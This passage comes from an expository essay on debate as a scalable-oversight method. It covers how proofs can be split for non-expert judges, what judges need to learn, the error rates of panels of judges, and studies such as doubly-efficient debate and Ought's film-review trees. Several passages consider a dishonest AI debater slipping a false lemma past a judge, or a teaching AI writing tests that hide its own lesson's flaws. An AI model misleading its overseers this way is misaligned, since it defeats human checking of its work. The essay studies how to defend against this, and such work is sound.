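2. $(T^2+T+I)v = (\lambda^2+\lambda+1)v$.
3. $\lambda^2+\lambda+1 = \left(\lambda+\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac34$.
4. Let $\alpha$ be the number on the right of claim 3. Then $\alpha > 0$.
5. Claims 2 to 4 imply that $(T^2+T+I)v = \alpha v \neq 0$.
6. Claim 5 implies that $(T^2+T+I)^k v = \alpha^k v \neq 0$ for every positive whole number $k$.
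7. Claims 1 to 6 imply that $T^2+T+I$ is not nilpotent.

A judge who knows school algebra could rule on claims 3 and 4 without knowing what a vector is. Multiplying out the bracket proves claim 3. Claim 4 follows because a square is never negative, so $\alpha$ is at least $\tfrac34$.

For claim 1, the judge can look up the theorem that every operator on a real space with an odd number of dimensions has an eigenvalue. The judge has to understand the terms well enough to see that the theorem applies, but doesn't have to know why it is true, which would take much more linear algebra.

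They do have to notice the word "odd". Let $T$ turn every arrow in a two-dimensional plane by 120 degrees. $T$ has no eigenvector, because no arrow ends up along its original line. The arrows $v$, $Tv$ and $T^2v$ point in three evenly spaced directions and cancel out, so $T^2+T+I$ sends every arrow to zero and is therefore nilpotent. Doing the same in three separate planes gives an example in six dimensions. A dishonest debater could therefore present the whole proof for six dimensions, and only claim 1 would be false.

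Claim 2 needs some linear algebra. Since $Tv = \lambda v$, applying $T$ again gives $T(\lambda v) = \lambda Tv = \lambda^2 v$, and adding $Tv$ and $v$ gives the result. Claim 7 needs the definition of nilpotent.

Claims 5 and 6 look like school algebra, but they depend on more than that. Write $S$ for $T^2+T+I$. Claim 6 uses the step

$$S(Sv) = S(\alpha v) = \alpha S(v) = \alpha^2 v,$$

and the middle equality holds because $S$ is an operator. It can fail for other rules. Suppose $S$ squared every entry of a vector, and $v$ was a 2 followed by six zeros. Then $Sv$ would start with 4, which is $2v$, but applying $S$ again would give 16, which is $8v$ rather than $4v$. A judge who mistook $S$ for an ordinary number would accept claim 6 as it stands, correctly, but would also accept it for this rule, where it is false.

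Claim 5 also has a small gap. Its assertion that $\alpha v$ isn't zero is true only if $v$ isn't zero, which comes from claim 1. Claims 2 to 4 would all hold even if $v$ were zero. Anyone who knows the subject will fill the gap without noticing, but a judge ruling on claim 5 alone may not have seen claim 1.

### What a wrong symbol can do

Suppose the AI had ended claims 5 and 6 with "$> 0$" instead of "$\neq 0$", an easy slip to make just after showing that $\alpha > 0$. But $\alpha$ is a number, while $\alpha v$ is a vector of seven numbers, which is not normally greater or less than zero. Comparing the entries with zero one at a time doesn't make the claim true. If $T = I$, every nonzero vector is an eigenvector, including $(1, -1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. Then $\alpha$ is 3 and $\alpha v$ is $(3, -3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, which has one entry above zero and one below.

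A judge who has never learned what a vector is will probably miss this, because the product of two positive numbers is positive and $v$ looks like a number. A careful judge might ask whether $v$ could be negative and reject the claim for that reason. Even this judge couldn't tell whether the mistake ruins the proof. It doesn't, because the proof only needs $\alpha^k v$ to be nonzero.

So the judge might approve a false claim, or rule against a debater over a harmless slip that the opponent pointed out, even though the debater's conclusion is true. In this case, teaching the judge for a few minutes what a vector is would prevent both mistakes. The AI shouldn't decide which terms to teach by how simple a claim looks, since claims 5 and 6 look almost as simple as claim 4.

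### The same proof in three claims

The AI could also split the proof like this:

1. $T$ has a real eigenvalue with an eigenvector $v$, and $v$ is not zero.
2. There is a positive number $\alpha$ for which $(T^2+T+I)v = \alpha v$.
3. Claims 1 and 2 imply that $T^2+T+I$ is not nilpotent.

Claim 2 now contains the old claims 2 to 5, without the comparison of $\alpha v$ with zero, and claim 3 contains the old claim 6. The judge sees the old claims only if the opponent disputes the claim that contains them.

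This version is easier for the judge because fewer facts pass from one claim to the next. Claim 7 in the first version depended on six earlier claims, while claim 3 here depends on two. To rule on claim 3, all the judge needs to know about $\alpha$ is that it is positive and that $T^2+T+I$ multiplies $v$ by it, not that it equals $\lambda^2+\lambda+1$.

The new split also makes the earlier mistakes less likely. "Positive" now describes a number, so the word makes sense, and claim 3 explicitly uses the fact from claim 1 that $v$ isn't zero.

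| What the opponent disputes | Terms the judge has to learn |
|---|---|
| Claim 1 | vector, operator, eigenvector |
| Claim 2, the effect of $T^2+T+I$ on $v$ | vector, operator, eigenvector |
| Claim 2, the algebra showing that $\alpha$ is positive | none |
| Claim 3 | vector, operator, nilpotent |

No single dispute requires the judge to know all four terms. This saves the judge little learning here because the proof is short and all four terms come early in linear algebra. With a longer argument, the judge could skip whole subjects.

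### Following only the disputed branch

The nested version suits debate particularly well. The first debater presents a few claims, including the claim that the others together imply the conclusion. The opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater can either split it into smaller claims, from which the opponent picks again, or let the judge rule on it. If the judge can't tell that the claim is true, the opponent wins.

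The judge therefore needs only the terms along one path through the argument. For a path $P$, let $M_P$ be the set of missing concepts the judge would have to learn, and let $r_P$ be the time needed to follow the dispute once those concepts are clear. The opponent chooses the path, so the time budget $B$ has to cover the most expensive one:

$$\max_P \left( r_P + \sum_{i \in M_P} t_i \right) \le B.$$

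In the earlier example with ten levels of concepts, learning one concept at the top and everything behind it took 112 hours. Suppose a judge can instead learn to use a concept as a black box in half an hour. If the opponent disputes only the top concept's definition, the judge spends four hours on that concept and half an hour on each of the three terms in its definition, a total of 5.5 hours. If the dispute reaches the bottom level, the judge fully learns one concept on each level, which takes 40 hours, and learns the other 18 as black boxes, which takes nine. The total of 49 hours is less than half of 112 but still more than a working week.

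The half-hour is a guess, and it would be far too low if a concept's properties were hard to state in words the judge knew. The calculation also assumes that the opponent can find the faulty claim, which isn't always possible.

The saving is less certain in amplification, because a person has to choose useful subquestions before they understand the problem, and choosing them may be nearly as hard as solving it. In debate, an AI that already has a proof can use the whole proof to decide where to split it.

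### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a similar result for long computations. The judge checks only the step the opponent names as wrong, using the earlier lines the opponent points out, as in the later proof that about 23 bits are enough to judge a million steps. The basic version of the protocol needs the same number of human judgements whether the reasoning has a hundred steps or a billion.

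If solving the problem alone takes $N$ steps, the honest debater's work grows at most in proportion to $N \log N$, which is not much more. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The original theory of debate also gave the honest debater unlimited power, which no real AI has. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly.

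The theorem assumes that a person with enough time could have checked the whole written argument, and that the debaters can accurately predict what human judges would say about any step of it. It also treats human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question in a single step. A question about supersymmetry therefore counts as one judgement, the same as a question about a misplaced comma. Like the 23-bit bound, the theorem leaves out the time a judge needs to learn the terms.

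Brown-Cohen and his co-authors have in mind tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where human raters would see a few sentences instead of the whole document. One of those sentences may depend on a definition forty pages earlier, which the opponent then has to include among the lines it shows the judge. If the definition uses legal terms, the judge has to know those too.

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem in which human answers are partly random. In their example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out studies with clear flaws in their methods. The AI predicts that 75% of people would call one study flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the AI wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

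This version also requires that a small change in people's answers not have a large effect on the final result. An average meets this condition because changing one person's answer barely moves it, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes fails because changing one answer reverses the result. The number of human judgements grows with the square of $K$, a measure of how sensitive the result is.

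A constant number of judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and $K = 1$, the judge would have to collect about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, and the honest side would be guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning. The proof is meant to show how the number of judgements grows, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer. The caffeine example also has prerequisites, since raters can't usefully say whether a study's methods are flawed unless they know something about how to run a trial.

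### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Mathematicians have also used this approach on a real proof that hardly anyone had studied in detail. In *Liquid tensor experiment* (December 2020), Peter Scholze asked for help checking a proof that he and Dustin Clausen had found. They wanted to replace topological spaces, the standard way of describing closeness and continuity, with new objects called condensed sets. They needed their theorem to show that this would work for real functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions.

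Scholze had worked out the difficult part in his head during a week in July 2019, according to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021). He thought the theorem might be his most important, and wrote that being "99.9% sure is not enough". Study groups around the world had been working through condensed mathematics, but as far as he knew, all had stopped before this proof. He also expected other mathematicians to use the theorem without examining its proof, so a mistake might never come to light. Debate has the same weakness if no opponent is able or willing to examine the argument behind a claim.

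Volunteers led by Johan Commelin set out to write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. By 20 January 2021 they had written the statement they wanted to prove first, and Commelin told other Lean users in *liquid tensor experiment* (2021) that the work could proceed in two independent strands. One was to prove this statement, a highly technical theorem from Scholze's lecture notes. Scholze had said it was a strong enough stepping stone to the main theorem. They finished this proof on 29 May 2021, less than six months after his request, and it covered the part he had been least sure of. They completed the main theorem on 14 July 2022, after about nineteen months.

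They kept a blueprint, a readable version of the proof with links to the Lean code and a graph of which lemmas depended on which. Commelin posted separate pieces on a discussion board, and people volunteered for the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, saw a request for help with Gordan's lemma, which was close to his own work in combinatorial geometry, and finished it in a week.

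Lean lets people use a lemma before anyone has proved it. Commelin and Topaz give an example involving condensed abelian groups, one of the new kinds of object. The contributors needed to know that these groups form an abelian category, because a large body of standard algebra would then apply to them. They could state this with a placeholder for the proof, and anyone could then use the algebra. Someone else could divide the missing proof into six smaller placeholders and fill them in one by one, while Lean kept track of which were still empty.

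Listing the required properties could also make a concept unnecessary. In the 2022 talk *Breaking the one-mind-barrier*, Commelin describes how the group wrote down what the proof needed from a construction called a Breen–Deligne resolution, then discovered an easier object that behaved in a similar way. An AI that first listed what its argument needed from a concept might likewise find a simpler one for the judge to learn.

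### How much each contributor needed to know

The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) names nineteen people who worked on the mathematics, including Scholze, and several more who gave technical help. Commelin led the project that verified the proof, though his own attempts to understand it on paper had "all failed dramatically". He told an audience that contributors "don't need to understand the big picture". This is strong evidence that people can work soundly on an argument too large for them to hold in mind at once.

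This case is weaker evidence about a judge who lacks the prerequisites. Commelin and Topaz distinguish between the breadth of a piece of mathematics, meaning how many subjects it draws on, and its depth within each subject. Splitting the proof greatly reduced the breadth that each person needed. Mehta could prove his lemma without knowing about condensed sets, but he already knew combinatorial geometry. Nearly everyone involved had years of mathematical training, and no one recorded how much each person had to learn for their part. Scholze was also available throughout to answer questions. Someone who knew only school algebra could have done very little of the work.

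The contributors also had a harder task than a judge, because they had to write proofs and not just rule on them. But Lean checked that every piece was correct and that the pieces fitted together. A judge in an ordinary debate has no such program, and would have to rely on the opponent to notice if two lemmas used the same word in different senses.

Lean can't check whether the definitions mean what mathematicians think they mean. The main theorem is that certain objects, written Ext, are all zero. Commelin and Topaz point out that dishonest contributors could have defined Ext to always be zero, which would make the theorem true but worthless. The statement depends on several thousand definitions, far too many for a reader to inspect.

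The group therefore wrote five short files, each showing that one object in the theorem behaved as it should. One confirms that Lean's real numbers have the properties mathematicians expect. Another works out a case in which Ext should be nonzero and confirms that it is. Commelin and Topaz compare this to the saying that if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is a duck. An AI could teach a judge to use a concept as a black box in the same way, by giving a few examples of how it behaves instead of its full definition. But the files reassure mathematicians because mathematicians already know how these objects should behave. A judge new to Ext would have nothing to compare the examples with.

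## Checking the lemmas and the judge's grasp of them

A judge who learns a concept from a few examples may learn a slightly different concept from the one the teacher meant, and can then rule wrongly even though every lemma is true. A judge who understands every term perfectly can still miss a false lemma. Someone therefore has to check both the lemmas and the judge's understanding of them.

### Testing what the judge has learned

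Asking judges whether they understand isn't enough, because people can overestimate their own understanding. In a 2002 paper, *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how each one worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for plain facts and for procedures.

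Having the judge explain a concept back shows the teacher where the judge's understanding has gaps, and it can make an overconfident judge more cautious. But a judge can repeat the lesson's wording without being able to use the concept.

Understanding is harder to fake on cases the judge hasn't seen. Suppose an AI has taught the judge the word "nilpotent" with the earlier example, an operator that shifts a vector's seven entries to the right and puts a zero at the front. It could then ask whether the operator is still nilpotent if it puts the last entry at the front instead. It isn't, because applying it seven times returns every vector to where it started. A judge who only remembers that shifting the entries makes an operator nilpotent will get the question wrong. The judge should also answer without the AI's help, since the Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse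 once they lost access to it.

A short quiz can catch a serious misunderstanding, but it can't establish that a judge is highly reliable. With ten yes-or-no questions and a pass mark of eight, someone who guesses has a 5% chance of passing, while someone who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance. To be 95% confident that a judge's error rate is below 2%, a tester would need 149 correct answers in a row. At two minutes per question, that takes about five hours for a single concept. A developer could pool the results of many judges instead, but a good average wouldn't show whether a particular judge has understood the concept.

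The tester can also plant errors. The proof about $T^2+T+I$ works in seven dimensions and fails in six, so the tester can show the judge the six-dimensional version and see whether they approve claim 1. This directly measures how often a judge lets a false lemma through. It may make the judge seem more reliable than they are, because a judge who expects planted errors will look harder than usual, and because invented errors may be easier to spot than those in a real argument.

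The AI that taught the judge shouldn't write the test, because it may leave out the cases that its lesson got wrong. Even an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone may write poor questions. In a study where freelancers researched an AI's answers online, Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions to help people check its own answers. Experts thought only about 40% of those questions would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

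In debate, the opponent can give the judge a second lesson. The companies' economist in the merger case could explain what it means for a regression to allow for rents, and any difference between the two explanations would give the judge something specific to ask about. There is some evidence that hearing from both sides makes people less credulous. In the earlier of their two studies, Recchia and colleagues found that chatting with the AI moved people toward its original answer enough to take someone from 50% to about 83% confidence. For people who had first read an argument for each side, the equivalent figure was 74%. However, these people became more cautious about the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and they were reading arguments rather than lessons.

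### Fifty lemmas

Small error rates matter because they accumulate. Suppose an argument has 50 lemmas and a judge misjudges each one with probability 2%, independently of the others. The chance of judging all 50 correctly is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

To raise this to 95%, the judge could afford to misjudge only about one lemma in a thousand.

Adding judges looks like an easy remedy. If three judges rule on each lemma and the majority decides, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are. With independent errors, the probability of that is

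$$3 \times 0.02^2 \times 0.98 + 0.02^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

and the chance of getting all 50 lemmas right rises to about 94%.

If judges reject an argument whenever they reject one of its lemmas, a single judge accepts a sound argument only 36% of the time. The judge accepts an argument with one false lemma less than 1% of the time, because they would have to accept that lemma and the other 49. Rejecting a sound argument is safer than accepting an unsound one, but a protocol that rejects nearly two thirds of sound arguments isn't much use. The calculation also assumes that judges are as good at rejecting false lemmas as at accepting true ones, which is doubtful.

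A judge who rules only on the lemma that the opponent disputes has just one chance to make a mistake. That is a large advantage of debate if the opponent can find the faulty lemma.

### Judges with the same teacher

The 94% figure assumes that the three judges make their mistakes independently. They probably won't if the same AI taught all of them. If the AI doesn't mention that the number of dimensions has to be odd, all three judges will be ready to approve the six-dimensional proof, and a vote among them won't reveal the mistake.

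Suppose each judge still has a 2% error rate, but a fault in the lesson makes every judge wrong together on some lemmas. The table shows the chance of getting all 50 lemmas right.

| Share of each judge's errors that all judges make together | One judge | Majority of three | Limit as judges are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 94% | 100% |
| A quarter | 36% | 75% | 78% |
| Half | 36% | 60% | 61% |
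| All | 36% | 36% | 36% |

If half the errors are common to all the judges, three judges do almost as well as a thousand. It therefore makes more sense to add a second teacher than a fourth judge. The second teacher should preferably be a different model, since two copies of one model may share a misconception.

Nobody seems to have measured how strongly an AI's lessons make judges' errors coincide, but one study gives a hint. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten extra people who researched the same 48 questions without seeing any AI answers. These ten averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied two to three times as much. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much. Some of the clustering among the 106 is also automatic, because the AI was right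 75% of the time and anyone who always agreed with it would score exactly 75%. But a panel of judges loses its independence in the same way, because judges who all defer to the same AI are repeating its opinion.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the freelancers' growing confidence in the AI's wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Someone who expects the AI to be right may find a source that confirms one of its claims and take that as support for its conclusion. Participants in the second wave also became more confident in the AI's wrong answers, even though they could earn $15 for each question they answered correctly.

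The same team also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, Recchia and colleagues found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But if the team is right, part of the original success came from what people already knew, and a judge who lacks the prerequisites would have much less to contribute.

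Judges would be less exposed to this bias if they didn't know which ruling the AI was arguing for. A protocol could teach the terms and test the judge on them before revealing the AI's conclusion, though in consultancy the judge will soon learn it anyway.

### Ought's film reviews

In 2020 Ought tested whether people who each see only one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was likely false, with a claim tree: the main claim, several subclaims supporting it, and quotations supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument.

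None of the judges read the review. One might see the main claim and the subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see only one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people rated each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments, including ratings of simpler versions of each tree. People who saw the main claim alone did no better than chance.

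The judges disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how the researchers combined their ratings. The best rule for the full trees, which had two levels of support, rejected a step if roughly the lowest rating it received was under 23%. With this rule, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one false claim, giving a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.42 and an accuracy of 0.69. The researchers chose the rule after seeing the data, so these figures probably overstate how well the method works. When they used the median rating and required at least 75%, accuracy fell to 0.55. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.51.

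To study the mistakes, Ought used a rule between these two, under which the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that he emphasised the film's politics and that he was excited that it was spreading. Together they sound convincing, but he was glad about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation showed what was missing.

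Short quotations could also mislead judges. One review called some activists "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant that they were immature adults, but judges could easily think they were still at school. The evidence against that reading was scattered through the review.

The method rejected twelve true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these rejections, and in six cases the evidence was too indirect to fit in a small tree. For example, a reviewer may show that he likes a film through two paragraphs of description without ever praising it in a quotable sentence.

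Most judges also leaned toward believing what they read, with average ratings above 50% even for many claims the experts had written to be false. Such a judge may accept nearly every true lemma and still accept a large share of the false ones, so a single error rate can hide how often the judge accepts false lemmas, which is the error that matters most.

All this happened with material that required no specialist background. Ought hoped eventually to have judges spot-check experts' arguments in fields the judges knew nothing about, but it didn't try that in this experiment.

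### How much a passed check proves

In computer science, an interactive proof has a powerful prover try to convince a weaker verifier by answering its questions. The classical theory assumes the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that verifier with a person who makes mistakes.

Each of their checks has two numbers. One is $q$, the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check properly. The other is $c$, the lowest chance that the person does it properly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so the chance that a false claim passes is at most

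$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person decides in advance what risk of accepting a false claim to tolerate, say 5%. Each passed check multiplies the remaining risk by $\bar q$. The person accepts the claim once the remaining risk is down to 5% and rejects it if any check fails. This limit holds however cleverly the AI chooses its answers, provided the values of $q$ and $c$ are right.

More checks give better protection against a false claim but give a true claim more chances to fail. If the AI answers adequately with probability at least $a$, Zhang and colleagues can guarantee only that a true claim survives $n$ checks with probability at least $(ac)^n$. For some tasks, no number of checks meets the targets for both rejecting false claims and accepting true ones.

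Their example is a conference timetable with ten sessions and 100 requirements, such as a speaker not being in two places at once. If there is a clash, checking one requirement at random has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. For an organiser who does each check properly 90% of the time, $\bar q$ is 0.991, so it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of missing a clash below 5%. That organiser would almost certainly get some of the 332 checks wrong, so the guarantee for a timetable with no clashes is practically worthless. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and would show whether there is a clash if the organiser made no mistakes.

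The same difficulty arises in an argument with 50 lemmas, one of them false. Even a perfect judge who checked one lemma at random per pass would need 149 passes to reach the 5% target, about three times as many checks as going through every lemma once. Random spot checks are useful only if each has a good chance of exposing a flaw.

Some tasks do have checks like that. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices takes thousands of small operations. To test a claimed product, one can multiply it by a random vector of zeros and ones, multiply the same vector by the two original matrices in turn, and compare the results. If the product is wrong, at least half of these vectors will expose the error. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five of these checks limited the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3% and guaranteed that a correct one would pass at least 91%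 of the time. Four checks left too much risk, and six rejected too many correct products. Redoing the whole multiplication once left a risk of up to 6.2%, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that a person was more likely to make a mistake on one big task.

That comparison depends on made-up figures for how demanding each task is. The full multiplication also met both targets when its assumed difficulty was halved. No people took part in the research, so nobody knows what $c$ is for a real judge, let alone one who has just learned the relevant concepts. A quiz average wouldn't be enough, since the theorem requires a value of $c$ that holds even when the AI words its answers to make the check harder.

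Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. These didn't use the formal checks, so they don't test the theorem, but they give an idea of what happens when the questioner lacks the knowledge it needs. On GPQA's science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its incorrect ones. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the incorrect ones, so its approval was no longer evidence that an answer was correct. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A human judge with many missing prerequisites could easily do the same. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its incorrect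 ones.

### Verifying a critique or taking it on trust

A critic can help by showing the judge what to check, but the judge still has to check it. In experiments reported in May 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared judges that heard only from the AI that proposed a solution with judges that also heard from a critic. The judges were language models, and the tasks were programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, by about 14 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. One of those gains shrank to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

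The researchers read samples of the rulings to see whether judges had worked anything out for themselves. In the three successful pairs, judges had done so in at least 91% of the correct rulings after a debate. In the other two, having a critic seemed to make judges do less of their own reasoning. The share fell from 82% to 31% in one pair and from 67% to 53% in the other, because judges often summarised the critic instead of checking its claims. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. With only five pairs, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* can't show which of these problems mattered more.

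*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case in which checking worked. The problem was to build a tree, a branching diagram with a single root, whose branch sizes added up to a given number. A branch here means any point in the tree together with everything below it. The proposed program rejected totals smaller than the number of points, but it would accept a total of 3 for three points, when the smallest possible total is 5 (a root with two points directly below it). A judge without a critic tried the sample cases and approved the program. After the critic gave the counterexample, the judge worked out the minimum, traced the case and changed its ruling, which required understanding only one small fact about trees rather than the whole program.

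In another case, a program gave the right answer for every whole number except 0. The critic pointed this out, and the judge drew up a table of test cases that looked like a careful check. But the row for 0 relied on a special rule that wasn't in the program, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing debate on problems with known answers before relying on it in a new subject. The test should measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and someone should read the rulings to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A developer could also require human judges to submit the calculation they did or the counterexample they tried, and have someone compare it with the original argument.

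## Concepts whose parts cannot be learned apart

Splitting an argument into lemmas helps only if the judge can learn the terms separately, and some ideas have parts that must be learned together. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of those who have it but also wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. A judge could learn what each of these numbers means and pass a quiz on all three, yet still believe that someone who tests positive is probably ill. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. But 99 of the 990 healthy people test positive too, so only 9 of the 108 positive results, about 8%, come from people who are ill. The judge has to combine all three numbers to see this.

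### Element interactivity

The psychologist John Sweller based cognitive load theory, a theory of teaching, on the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) defines an element as anything a learner has to process and learn. Elements interact if the learner has to consider them together to understand them, and element interactivity is the number of elements a learner must hold in mind at once.

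Learning the symbols for the chemical elements is hard because there are so many, but element interactivity is low. A student can learn that Na stands for sodium without knowing that Cl stands for chlorine. Balancing a chemical equation is hard because changing one number can require changing the others.

Chen and colleagues count 28 elements in solving $a/b = c$ for $a$, including each symbol, the goal, and every step in multiplying both sides by $b$ and cancelling. For an expert they count 1, because the expert remembers the whole solution as a single chunk. The counting method is rough, and they say that only very large differences are likely to show up in experiments.

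Some estimates put the number of new, interacting elements that a person can handle at only two or three. If someone can combine at most $m$ items at a time, each new chunk replaces up to $m$ items with one. Turning $N$ elements into a single chunk therefore takes at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{N-1}{m-1} \right\rceil$$

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the 28 elements in the equation, that is 9 chunks if $m$ is 4 and 14 if $m$ is 3. If each chunk took 26 practice attempts of two minutes, as in the earlier estimate for reaching 95% accuracy, nine would take nearly eight hours. Most judges learned this algebra at school, but an argument in an unfamiliar subject may contain many lines that are just as dense.

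Written notes and worked examples both help, because the judge no longer has to remember every element while working on a few of them. In the disease example, a table showing what happens to 1,000 people would provide most of the help the judge needs.

### Teaching the parts first

Pollock, Chandler and Sweller (2002), in *Assimilating complex information*, tested whether novices learn complex material better if they first study its elements one at a time. In their four experiments, one group first studied the elements in isolation, without the connections needed to understand them, and then studied the full material. The control group studied the full material both times.

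Novices learned more when they started with the isolated elements. People who already knew more about the subject did about equally well either way. In another experiment by Pollock, people who had gained nothing from the isolated stage in one subject benefited from it in another, which suggests that the difference came from what they knew about each subject rather than from their general ability.

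Later results are mixed. Blayney, Kalyuga and Sweller (2015), in *Using Cognitive Load Theory to Tailor Instruction*, taught 171 accounting students to do calculations such as how much raw material a factory should buy in February. If the factory expects to sell 120 units and wants 3 more in stock, it has to make 123. At 50 kg each, these need 6,150 kg of material, and the student then adjusts that figure for changes in the stock of material. One group entered the intermediate results in separate spreadsheet cells, while the other had to write the whole calculation as one formula.

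Students who had done badly on a preliminary test scored 5.98 out of 10 with separate steps and 5.15 with a single formula, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who had done well scored 7.08 with separate steps and 8.36 with a single formula. Blayney and colleagues think the separate steps hindered these students by making them process things they already knew. In an earlier study with less experienced students, the same team found that separate steps clearly helped novices. But when 72 trainee physical therapists learned to analyse how people walk, those who first watched separate videos of each phase of a step found the lesson less effortful but scored no higher on the tests.

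An AI should therefore find out what a judge already knows before deciding how finely to divide a lesson. In a second experiment with 85 students, Blayney and colleagues found that students whose format was chosen using the preliminary test averaged 7.17, compared with 5.97 for students who got a format at random.

The experiments are less encouraging about a judge who learns only the terms in a disputed lemma, which is something like completing Pollock's first phase and perhaps never reaching the second. Blayney and colleagues accept that isolated elements may give only a partial understanding, and rely on the later, complete lesson to fix that. Pollock's learners all eventually studied the full material, so her results can't show how well someone would do after only the first phase.

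Even a glossary may help less than it seems to. *Rethinking pre-training* (Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 136 university students on the effect of studying a glossary and diagrams of the main concepts before solving problems. This reduced the mental load caused by the way the material was presented, but among students with little prior knowledge it didn't significantly reduce the load caused by the complexity of the material itself.

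A judge can safely stop after the isolated stage if the disputed lemma depends on only one or two new ideas. Otherwise the AI also has to teach how the ideas connect, which takes time that the earlier budget formula leaves out.

### Threshold concepts

In 2003 the education researchers Jan Meyer and Ray Land proposed that some ideas, which they called threshold concepts, change how a student sees a whole subject. A common example is opportunity cost in economics, the value of the best alternative someone gives up by making a choice. A student who grasps it starts to see costs where no money changes hands, such as the wages a person gives up by going to university.

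According to Meyer and Land, a threshold concept connects ideas that had seemed separate, and a student who has understood it is unlikely to go back to the old way of thinking. It is often hard to learn, and students may imitate the language of the subject for a long time without being able to think in it. A judge at that stage could easily overlook an opportunity cost in an argument about whether a factory should close.

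Probably no one can draw up a reliable list of these concepts. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom argued in 2007 that Meyer and Land's definition is too loose to identify them by experiment, even in principle. He also pointed out that a concept may be a threshold for one person and not for another. Someone who has run a small business may have been thinking about opportunity cost for years without knowing the name. An AI would therefore have to find out which ideas were changing how a particular judge reasoned, rather than just marking certain concepts in a prerequisite graph as thresholds and allowing extra time for them.

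### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning a genuinely new concept is impossible. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) trace his argument through three versions, published in 1975, 1981 and 2008.

Suppose a psychologist shows people shapes and tells them which ones are "daxes", and the people work out that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor thought all concept learning had to work like this, with the learner guessing what the concept means and testing the guess against examples. But to guess that daxes are the small or red things, a person must already be able to think of things as small or red. The examples only show which thought, among those the person can already have, goes with the word. If a concept can't be built from the learner's existing ones, the learner can't form the right guess.

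In 1981 Fodor added that very few everyday concepts can be defined in terms of others. He concluded that people must in some sense be born with nearly all of them, including the concept of a carburettor. Experience might "trigger" a concept and make it available, but he didn't count that as learning. By 2008 he thought that people couldn't learn even compound concepts such as "green or triangular".

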